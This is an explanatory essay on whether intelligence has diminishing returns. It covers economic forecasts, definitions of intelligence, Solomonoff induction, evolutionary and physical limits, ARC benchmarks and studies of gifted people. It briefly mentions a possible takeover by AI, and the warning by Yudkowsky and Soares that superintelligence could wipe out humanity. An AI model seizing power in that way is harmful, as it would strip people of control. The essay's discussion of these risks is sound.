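# Does intelligence have diminishing returns, and do tools or brains limit what humans can understand?

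## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

An input has diminishing returns when each further unit of it adds less output than the unit before. A second worker on a small field may nearly double the harvest, while a tenth adds only a few sacks. Some writers believe that intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new and hard problems, has diminishing returns, or that it approaches a ceiling which humans have almost reached. Others think that instruments, records and the slow spread of ideas between people have always limited human knowledge more than brains have. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have joined the debate, often using the same words for different things.

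The debate sharpened in 2026, when AI systems overtook experts in parts of mathematics and programming while daily life stayed much the same. That summer an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old algebra problem. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then said its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Yet the economics writer Noah Smith observed on his blog Noahpinion that people still commuted, sat at screens and collected salaries. Employment had held up, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable.

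Smith collected several explanations. The science writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. The investor Clifford Sosin thinks that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but produces no new facts, and that most of the world is too complex for the gaps to fill easily. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has an upper bound. Too little time may also have passed. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias essay *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* pointed out that software firms had not yet gone through one annual hiring plan since AI agents became plainly useful to them. An unchanged world in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for Teslo's, Sosin's or Chollet's view.

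Forecasts of the long-term future depend heavily on which view is right, so two people can agree about how capable AI will become and still expect very different futures. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes explosive growth as 30% a year, enough to double the world economy every two to three years. The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti instead suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040, a figure that *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes to their emphasis on bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's calculations, offered only as an illustration, in which replacing all cognitive labour raises total output by 19%. The economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to growth each year,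 and says in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that his view is not based on pessimism about the models. If greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits, the effects will go well beyond income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists much longer healthy lives among the possible benefits, and new weapons and a takeover by AI or by the people who control it among the dangers.

### The vocabulary of returns

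The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes of the "marginal returns to intelligence".

Marginal returns can shrink forever while the total grows without limit. If successive units of an input add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes more than 12,000 units to reach 10. If the units instead add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never passes 2. Both inputs have diminishing returns, but only the second shows saturation, where output approaches a fixed maximum however much input one adds.

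In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu illustrate saturation with a baseball batter. The batter's brain predicts the ball's path and coordinates dozens of muscles, so a better brain means more hits. But a batter with an infinitely better brain would still miss some balls, because they fly out of reach or arrive too quickly for any human arm.

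The batter's arm is a complementary input, meaning something needed alongside intelligence whose shortage limits what intelligence can achieve. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If each step takes an hour, a machine that summarises instantly cuts the total from two hours to one. This doubles output, but better summarising can't raise it further until someone speeds up the pipetting. Better summarising may then become more valuable again, so a low marginal return today need not be permanent.

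Returns need not fall smoothly either. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith argues that a technology often does little until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then local productivity jumps. He cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines. Someone who measured returns just below such a threshold would find them close to zero and would wrongly conclude that the next improvement would also add little.

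### Four claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from arguments that slide between different propositions. The Korea Times article, for example, cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while plants producing uranium and plutonium took 80%. That is a point about complementary inputs (and a limited one, since a small share of the cost can still be indispensable: Oppenheimer told Congress that without scientists there would have been no bomb). The same article also cites research on how much harder it has become to improve computer chips, which concerns the price of progress and leaves open what progress is worth. It helps to keep four claims apart:

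1. The ceiling claim: beyond some level, no mind could be more intelligent.
2. The shrinking-payoff claim: intelligence can keep rising, but each gain achieves less.
3. The rising-cost claim: each gain in intelligence costs more to produce than the last.
4. The tools claim: tools and communication, rather than brains, hold humans back.

Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. For example, only the ceiling claim holds for someone learning noughts and crosses who makes ten kinds of mistake, each of which loses the same number of games, and who corrects one kind per lesson. After ten lessons the learner plays perfectly, and nobody can play better. Until then, each lesson takes the same effort and wins the same number of extra games, and the learner loses because of bad judgement rather than a lack of tools such as paper.

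The batter is an example of the shrinking-payoff claim. Suppose the brain's predictions can improve without limit, and equal practice always improves them by the same amount. Each improvement still adds fewer hits than the last, because a growing share of the balls the batter misses are out of reach. The payoff can therefore shrink without a ceiling on prediction or a rise in the practice each improvement takes. The tools claim is also false here, as long as the batter is a beginner who loses more hits to misjudged swings than to a short reach.

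Progress can become harder without each advance getting smaller. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each advance still doubles the density. Similarly, if every generation of AI cost ten times as much as the previous one and solved twice as many open problems in medicine, the cost would rise steeply, but the benefit from each generation would also grow, with no sign of a ceiling. If human researchers with the same laboratories could not solve those problems, their brains would be the limit.

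The tools claim would apply to two chemists who each know half of a discovery and publish in journals that the other never reads. Their brains are good enough, and a single letter between them would complete the work. A cleverer chemist could also have derived the missing half alone, so intelligence can substitute for communication here. Extra intelligence would still bring its full benefit, and nothing in the example makes it scarce, hard to obtain or bounded. The pipetting case is different because thinking cannot move the fluid.

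The shrinking-payoff and rising-cost claims are especially easy to confuse, because both predict that a constant stream of money will buy less and less. Write *C* for spending, *I* for intelligence and *Y* for whatever the intelligence achieves. Then

$$\frac{dY}{dC} = \frac{dY}{dI} \times \frac{dI}{dC}.$$

The left side is what one more dollar achieves. The shrinking-payoff claim is about the first factor on the right, achievement per unit of intelligence, and the rising-cost claim is about the second, intelligence per dollar. A chart of results against spending shows only their product. Smith reports a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each new unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This is evidence about the second factor, as is the model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026),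 in which extra computing power adds less and less capability. Neither result measures what the extra capability is worth.

### Three meanings of intelligence

Testing any of these claims requires a definition of "intelligence", and researchers have never agreed on one. In 1986, two psychologists asked two dozen prominent colleagues to define it and got two dozen somewhat different answers. Three meanings matter most here. The most common is the everyday one, the ability to solve new and hard problems. By that standard, a machine that settles an 87-year-old conjecture is very intelligent, no matter how it acquired that ability.

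A broader meaning comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who boiled dozens of earlier definitions down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give a total reward of at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one complicated environment and fails everywhere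 else.

This measure has an upper limit because its weights add up to no more than 1. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) identifies the top scorer as AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's. The measure also has diminishing returns, because the total weight of all environments above a given level of complexity shrinks as that level rises. But both features come from how Legg and Hutter set up the sum, so we can't use them to infer how much a real mind could achieve by mastering the complicated environments. Nobody can work out how far humans are from the maximum score either, because no program can calculate *K* in general.

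The third meaning separates intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two learners have the same starting knowledge and the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He separates the two because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data. He does not present this as the only valid definition, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion reduces to it. On Chollet's definition, an AI system could outperform every living mathematician and still be less intelligent than a child, if it needed vastly more examples to learn each new thing. Efficiency could also stop improving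 while skill kept rising.

### Why "ten times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning

One length can be ten times another because both are measured from zero in the same unit. Intelligence has no such unit. An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to other people, with 100 as the average, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 100. On Legg and Hutter's measure, no agent could score ten times as high as one that scored 0.2. On Chollet's measure, "ten times as intelligent" might mean needing a tenth of the practice to reach the same skill, but the ratio would differ from task to task. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains that the research group METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a human would need. On that measure, "ten times as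 intelligent" would mean completing tasks ten times as long.

The choice of scale can even decide whether progress appears to slow down or speed up. Suppose a system that works step by step has four versions, each making half as many errors as the one before, and that the errors occur at random.

| Version | Steps done correctly | Gain in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate so far | Average number of steps to the first error | Gain in steps |
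|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – | 0 | 10 | – |
| B | 95% | 5 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 98.75% | 1.25 | 3 | 80 | 40 |

Progress is fading if we measure it by the share of correct steps, steady if we measure it by halvings of the error rate, and accelerating if we measure it by how far the system gets before its first error. All three descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the job. The share of correct steps is a fair guide to value in sorting mail, where each mistake does about the same harm. But a single error ruins a long proof, so the distance to the first error is a better guide there. Anyone who says that returns to intelligence are diminishing therefore has to specify which output they mean, as well as which input.

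### Is intelligence a single quantity at all?

A more radical objection is that no single scale could measure intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that intelligence can grow exponentially, or at any other rate, only if it can be measured as one quantity, and they doubt that it can. Building such a measure would mean listing the kinds of task, weighting them and combining the scores, and for every way of doing this there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. AI systems make the problem acute because they have what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence", an unfamiliar mixture of abilities that includes superhuman insight alongside mistakes that few people would make.

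Human test results offer some support for treating intelligence as a single quantity. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman named the g-factor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this is at best a fact about one species. Hanson asks whether the correlation comes from a few general methods of learning or from better brain hardware running a large library of specific ones. He thinks hardware is the likelier explanation, so he expects AI that excels at mathematics and code to take decades to spread through the rest of the economy. If general methods were the explanation, a gain in mathematics would carry over to most other work far more quickly.

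Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence (a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking) could wipe out humanity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they cite a paper by the computer scientist Ernest Davis as an example of the objection, and they agree that intelligence is not a simple number and that capabilities can hit plateaus. But they point out that animal intelligence is not a simple number either, and humans still far outstrip chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

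They are right that this kind of comparison needs no common scale. If one mind does better than another at nearly every task, almost any sensible weighting of the tasks will rank it higher, and the dispute over Model X and Model Y hardly matters. When each is better at some tasks, as AI systems and humans were in 2026, the ranking depends on the weighting. The chimpanzee comparison also doesn't settle whether intelligence has diminishing returns. It shows that one large gap in ability had enormous consequences, but without a unit for measuring ability, nobody can say whether another gap of the same size would have as large an effect, or whether one is possible.

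## Is there an upper limit to intelligence, and are humans near it?

Chollet thinks that intelligence has a ceiling and that able humans are already close to it. In posts from March 2026, he objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that can rise forever, like height. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compared improving it to polishing a ball, which hardly changes once it is nearly a perfect sphere. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell quotes this passage and disputes it.

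The ratio comes from Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which compares the skill a learner gains with the experience it uses. Suppose nobody could master a certain game in fewer than ten rounds, because fewer rounds don't reveal enough about its rules. Someone who needs twelve is already close to the optimum, and a perfect learner would save only two rounds.

Chollet grants that even clever individuals fall slightly short of the bound. He also expects machines to have greater speed, larger working memories and perfect recall, but he doesn't count these advantages as intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from tools. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person but ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Chollet could therefore be right about the bound even if machines far outperformed people.

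### The best possible learner

Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The task is to predict the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of data. The method works as follows:

1. List every program that a general-purpose computer could run.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more.
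3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the symbols seen so far.
4. Predict the next symbol by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.
5. Observe the symbol that actually comes, and go back to step 3.

After 01010101, for example, one program that fits the data prints "01" forever. Others print those eight symbols and then do something else, but they need extra instructions and so get less weight. The method therefore assigns a high probability to 0 as the next symbol.

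It makes remarkably few errors. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data, and let *p*ₜ be the probability that the method gives to the correct symbol at step *t*. The shortest program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and always survives step 3, so the probability of the whole sequence can never fall below that weight:

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times \cdots \geq 2^{-K}.$$

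Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − *p* is never more than −ln *p*, gives a limit on the total error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p_t) \leq K \ln 2 \approx 0.69K.$$

If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the errors add up to no more than about 69, even if the sequence never ends. Someone who always gave odds of fifty-fifty would pass that total at the 139th symbol. The method can also make at most 100 wrong guesses, because each one at least halves the product in the first formula. Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for data that involve chance, where the error is the distance from the true odds.

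No computer can carry out the method exactly. Weighing the programs requires knowing which of them will eventually print another symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can identify all the ones that run forever without printing one. A computer can approximate the answer by running the programs for longer, but it can't determine how much error remains. So, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate how far a person or a machine is from the optimum.

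The optimum is also less clearly defined when data are scarce, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change *K* by a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over a million symbols but can decide the outcome over ten. People are most impressive when they learn from a handful of examples, and there the performance of the "best" learner depends largely on which patterns happen to have short descriptions in its language.

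### Why no simple program can learn everything

The computer scientist Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple computer program can come close to Solomonoff's method, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

His proof starts by constructing, for any predictor, a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern that is easy to spot.

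The program for the troublesome sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence. Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least about *n* bits, and Legg showed that predictors only slightly more complex than this exist. Beyond a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working in a given formal system can't prove that a particular predictor can learn every such sequence.

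In this idealised setting, no program is a perfect learner. For every program, some longer program can learn sequences that the first cannot. This counts against the strict form of the claim that intelligence has an upper limit.

The practical consequences are less clear. A full text message holds more than a thousand bits, and a brain is far more complex than that. The sequences that simple predictors fail to learn are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one small program can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, which should cover most regularities that anyone will encounter. But this program tries every possible explanation up to a certain length, so after 100 symbols a single prediction could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

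Real minds therefore have to trade data against computation. A mind that can't search through many explanations needs more examples to find the right one, and a mind that made perfect use of its data might never finish computing. Chollet's ratio of skill to experience doesn't account for computation.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 2017, Chollet had gone further and denied that general intelligence exists. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

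Yudkowsky compares four ways of predicting coin flips. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another is Laplace's rule, which assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and estimates it from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

It starts at 1/2 and rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row. The other two predictors are a human and a machine that could somehow carry out Solomonoff induction. The table shows roughly what probability each would give to heads after several thousand flips. The last column adds a case that Yudkowsky does not use, in which the flips follow the binary digits of π.

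| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated, with heads due next | Binary digits of π, with heads due next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Human without tools | 0.73 | 0.07 | nearly 1 | 0.5 |
| Solomonoff induction | 0.73 | 0.07 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

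The fixed guess has a small early advantage on the first coin, and it is right whenever the next flip happens to be heads. Over a long run of flips, though, each predictor in the table handles a wider range of patterns than the one above it. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, and almost all of these have no pattern. In such a world, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The real world does have patterns, so some learners can be more general than others. MIRI's example also allows for learners more general than humans, but it can't show how useful the extra generality would be.

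Towell uses the same theorem against Chollet's newer claim. He argues that if human learning is close to optimal, it is only so for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of about seven companions or toolmaking steps. He contrasts these with protein folding, where thousands of parts affect one another at once. Researchers struggled with it for decades until the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict proteins' shapes.

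The theorem can't support this argument because it doesn't identify which real problems humans handle badly. AlphaFold is better evidence, but it learned from many known protein structures. Its success shows that a machine can find patterns too large for a person to hold in mind, an ability Chollet would attribute to memory, but not that it needs fewer examples than a person would.

### How far away is the optimum?

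We can't tell how close anyone is to a limit just from knowing that it exists. In 1824, the engineer Sadi Carnot showed that heat engines have a maximum efficiency. The steam engines of his day turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, and the best gas power stations now exceed 60%.

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason to think that humans are near the upper limit. DragonGod argues that somewhere between honeybees and humans, brains became able to learn anything that can be computed, given enough time and aids such as pen and paper. No further jump of this kind is possible, because that ability already covers everything computable. A superintelligence would be faster and have a larger memory, but it could not learn anything that people are fundamentally unable to learn.

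Even if that is correct, "given enough time" could mean a million years, and no person could solve such a problem in practice. One reader of DragonGod's post asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why someone ten points lower would not be one. If there is no sharp threshold, there may be no reason for the scale to stop at the cleverest human.

Another reader argued that humans are probably close to the bottom of the range. On an evolutionary timescale, our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon as some of them were clever enough, so we may be about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build one. This is a good reason not to assume that human ability is special, but our ancestors may have been clever enough long before then and also needed a stable climate or larger populations.

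### Did evolution stop at the point where intelligence stopped paying?

Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence. Some people infer that natural selection would have kept raising human intelligence until further increases brought little benefit, so humans must now be roughly at that point.

But selection for more brainpower stops when a further gain would lose as many surviving offspring as it adds. This can happen because the benefits shrink or because the drawbacks grow, and the drawbacks of a human brain are considerable. It uses 15–20% of the body's energy, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. Data centres don't have to be born, and their owners can buy more electricity, so the drawbacks that halted human brains are little evidence of where machines would have to stop.

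The benefits also differ, because selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children, and proving a great theorem may not lead to any. Free riding further weakens selection for intelligence. If one member of a band invents a better trap, the others can copy it without having to feed a brain capable of inventing it. Selection could therefore stop raising intelligence well below the level that would be best for the group.

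The wide spread of ability among people is another reason to doubt that humans are near an upper limit. If selection had pushed intelligence close to a limit, one might expect most people to be near it. Some of the differences between people probably come from slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, in which case a person with fewer of them would be cleverer without any change to the basic design of the brain. But thousands of genes affect intelligence, and new mutations keep arising, so considerable variation could survive even under strong selection.

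Estimates of when language arose range from about 50,000 to 150,000 years ago, so evolution may also have had too few generations to redesign the brain around it. Yudkowsky points out that our ancestors' brains grew over several million years despite their drawbacks. He infers in MIRI's reply that the returns to brain size increased during that period, as the brain's "software" improved. This doesn't show that returns were still increasing when the growth stopped.

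Chollet argued in 2017 that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that humans all share nearly the same brain design, so the differences between them are weak evidence about other designs. No human working alone could have reinvented the strategy of the board game Go and then beaten the world's best players, but the AI system AlphaGo Zero did so in three days of playing against itself. The best human performance was not the limit in Go, although Go is an unusually easy case because its rules are fixed and practice is unlimited.

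### Physical limits

Physics sets limits on any mind. Signals can't travel faster than light, and computation uses energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and DragonGod thinks it uses them very efficiently. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on one signal a second, each signal uses about 70 million times Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit. That comparison overstates the waste, since a synaptic signal does more than erase one bit, but it suggests that the brain has not reached the physical limit. Its signals are also slow, travelling at no more than about 120 metres a second, compared with 200 million for light in a glass fibre.

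Machines can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. DragonGod accepts this but doubts it will help much, because many useful searches grow exponentially. If each move in a plan has ten options, a brute-force planner needs ten times the computing power to look one move further ahead. But better methods can avoid much of the search, as good chess players do when they ignore most legal moves.

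Intelligence has physical limits, but they appear to be well above the level of the human brain. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to assume that something is harmless because it has a limit. In MIRI's reply, he notes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect you from one.

### Do humans learn more efficiently than machines?

Compared with machines, people seem to learn a lot from little data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The most advanced language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 50,000 to a million times as much.

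Driving shows a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting all 16 years of life before that as practice, Patel estimates that the teenager needs only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

One objection to such comparisons is that evolution did the equivalent of a model's early training, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the human genome holds at most about three gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution could not have stored that much learned detail in the genome, though it could have supplied a good method of learning and a sense of what to pay attention to.

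Another objection is that children also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel thinks the senses might raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, as *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also points out. The same essay considers whether children learn quickly because they can choose what to explore. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but the experiences children actually choose don't seem especially informative.

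Machines might also catch up simply by growing. The brain's 100 trillion synapses outnumber the parameters (adjustable numbers) of a leading model, which Patel puts at around 5 trillion, and larger models do learn more from the same data. Researchers at DeepMind described the relationship in 2022 with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

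*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the irreducible error, which no predictor can remove with the data available. If *N* becomes infinite, the second term disappears, but the third does not. With the researchers' values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, making a model infinitely large would cut the data needed for the same error by a factor of only about 8.5, if the model already had the best balance of size and data for its computing budget. According to this formula, size alone can't close a gap in data of a factor of thousands or more.

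But the formula measures only how well a model predicts text. A reader on Dwarkesh Patel's site pointed out that people would do much worse than language models at that task. The reader suggested comparing how quickly each learns a new language from the material provided, where a trained model may need fewer examples than a person. That comparison leaves out the trillions of tokens the model has already been trained on.

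Prior knowledge also explains some of the human advantage. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects, ladders and dangers. People's average time to finish it rose from under two minutes to over 20. Chollet's definition discounts what a learner already knows, so part of the speed that looks like intelligence in a familiar setting should not count towards his ratio.

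More basically, the size of the gap between people and machines doesn't show how close people are to the optimum. A person may need a millionth of a machine's data because the person is close to the optimum, or because the machine is very far from it.

### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test learning on unfamiliar problems. In its first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers had two to ten members of the public try each puzzle and kept only those that at least two people solved. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people can therefore solve all of the puzzles, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. That result dates from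 November 2025 and comes from a public competition, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest systems could do a year later.

ARC-AGI-2 mainly measures whether a solver can complete its puzzles. Every solver gets the same few examples, so a high score requires learning from little data during the test. But a solved puzzle counts the same whether the solver had previously practised on ten similar puzzles or ten million.

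ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency. It consists of small games without instructions, and players must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, points out that interactive tests can record how many actions a player takes. The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to machine actions. If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions and a machine finishes in 100, the machine earns 1%. The benchmark comes from the second-best first-time player, so it is well above average human performance.

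In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Because the scoring involves squaring, a score that low can reflect slow solutions as well as failures. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up, which gives the fairest comparison between models. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing its working memory.

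ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, once the model had grasped how a game worked, it needed fewer actions than the human benchmark to carry out a solution. Strong human players had therefore not reached the minimum number of actions. However, the test counts only what happens inside each game, not the data Astra was trained on, so a machine can beat people on ARC-AGI-3 and still have needed far more experience overall.

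## How much does extra ability gain where it has been measured?

To find out what extra ability is worth, we need recorded results from cases where ability varies, because knowing how close people are to the best possible learner would not tell us. We have such results for people, chess programs and language models.

### Does ability stop mattering above some level?

The popular threshold hypothesis holds that a higher IQ stops helping beyond a certain point, often put at 120. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested this in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, using four long-running surveys that followed 48,558 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The surveys measured ability in youth and later recorded education, work, health and social lives. The researchers compared straight-line relationships, in which each extra point of ability brings the same benefit, with curved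 ones that could flatten or turn down.

The straight line explained on average between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation between people, depending on the outcome. Letting the line curve explained only another 0.1% on average. Brown and colleagues found no level at which higher scores stopped being beneficial. Even the highest figure, 25.6%, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 and leaves most of the variation unexplained.

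But general surveys include few people of extreme ability. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about 65 of the 48,558 participants would have an IQ above 145. A plateau that began at that level would hardly show up in the results.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, fills this gap. It has followed more than 5,000 people, most of whom it selected at age 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish between these children, who nearly all score close to the maximum, so Stanley's team gave them the SAT, an exam for university applicants four or five years older.

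About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, counting law and medical degrees. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that about 25% of the children who had scored in the top 1 in 100 had one by age 33. The figure was over 30% for the top 1 in 200 and over 50% for the top 1 in 10,000.

These groups grew up at slightly different times, so comparisons within a group are more reliable than comparisons between groups. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years after the test, 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and 1% of the population. In the top quarter, 10.5% had incomes in the top 5% nationally, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter.

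Differences within the top 1% therefore matter a great deal, and they matter more for patents than for pay. The bottom quarter of the top 1% were no more likely than the average American to have a top-5% income, but they were still in their thirties, and many people earn the most later in life. Even in the top 1 in 10,000, only 15% of participants ever secured a patent.

Some of the difference may come from schooling. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one of these studies had some form of accelerated education. If nearly everyone had it, acceleration alone can't explain why the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter, but the top quarter might have had more of it. Lubinski and Benbow point out that similar differences remain between people with the same level of education from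 universities of similar quality, but this doesn't rule out an effect of earlier schooling.

Lubinski and Benbow argue that some studies found a threshold because their tests were too easy, their samples too small, the achievements they measured too common and their follow-ups too short. If a test gives the same top score to a very able child and an exceptional one, any later difference between them will look unrelated to ability.

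Research on creativity has had similar problems. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found that several studies supporting a threshold had small samples and disagreed about where it lay. Several larger studies found no threshold. Ability and creative achievement are weakly correlated in the general population (about 0.16), though most of that research relies on self-reported achievements.

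### Why the best-paid people may not be the cleverest

One large study appears to contradict all this. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at age 18 or 19 with their average pay over 11 years around the age of 40. Better-paid men had higher scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed flat at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

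The Swedish study measures the ability of people at each level of pay, while the American studies measure how well people at each level of ability do. The results can differ because very able people are rare. Suppose 900 people have moderate ability and 100 have high ability. In the moderate-ability group, 10% end up with good pay and 2% with enormous pay. In the high-ability group, 30% and 6% do. The good-pay group then contains 90 people of moderate ability and 30 of high ability, and the enormous-pay group contains 18 and 6. High-ability people make up a quarter of both pay groups, so average ability is the same in both, even though high ability triples a person's chance of enormous pay.

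In this example, ability helps people reach good pay but doesn't affect their chance of moving from there to enormous pay, which is one in six at either level of ability. The Swedish results could therefore show a real limit to how much ability raises pay, even if greater ability always improves a person's overall prospects.

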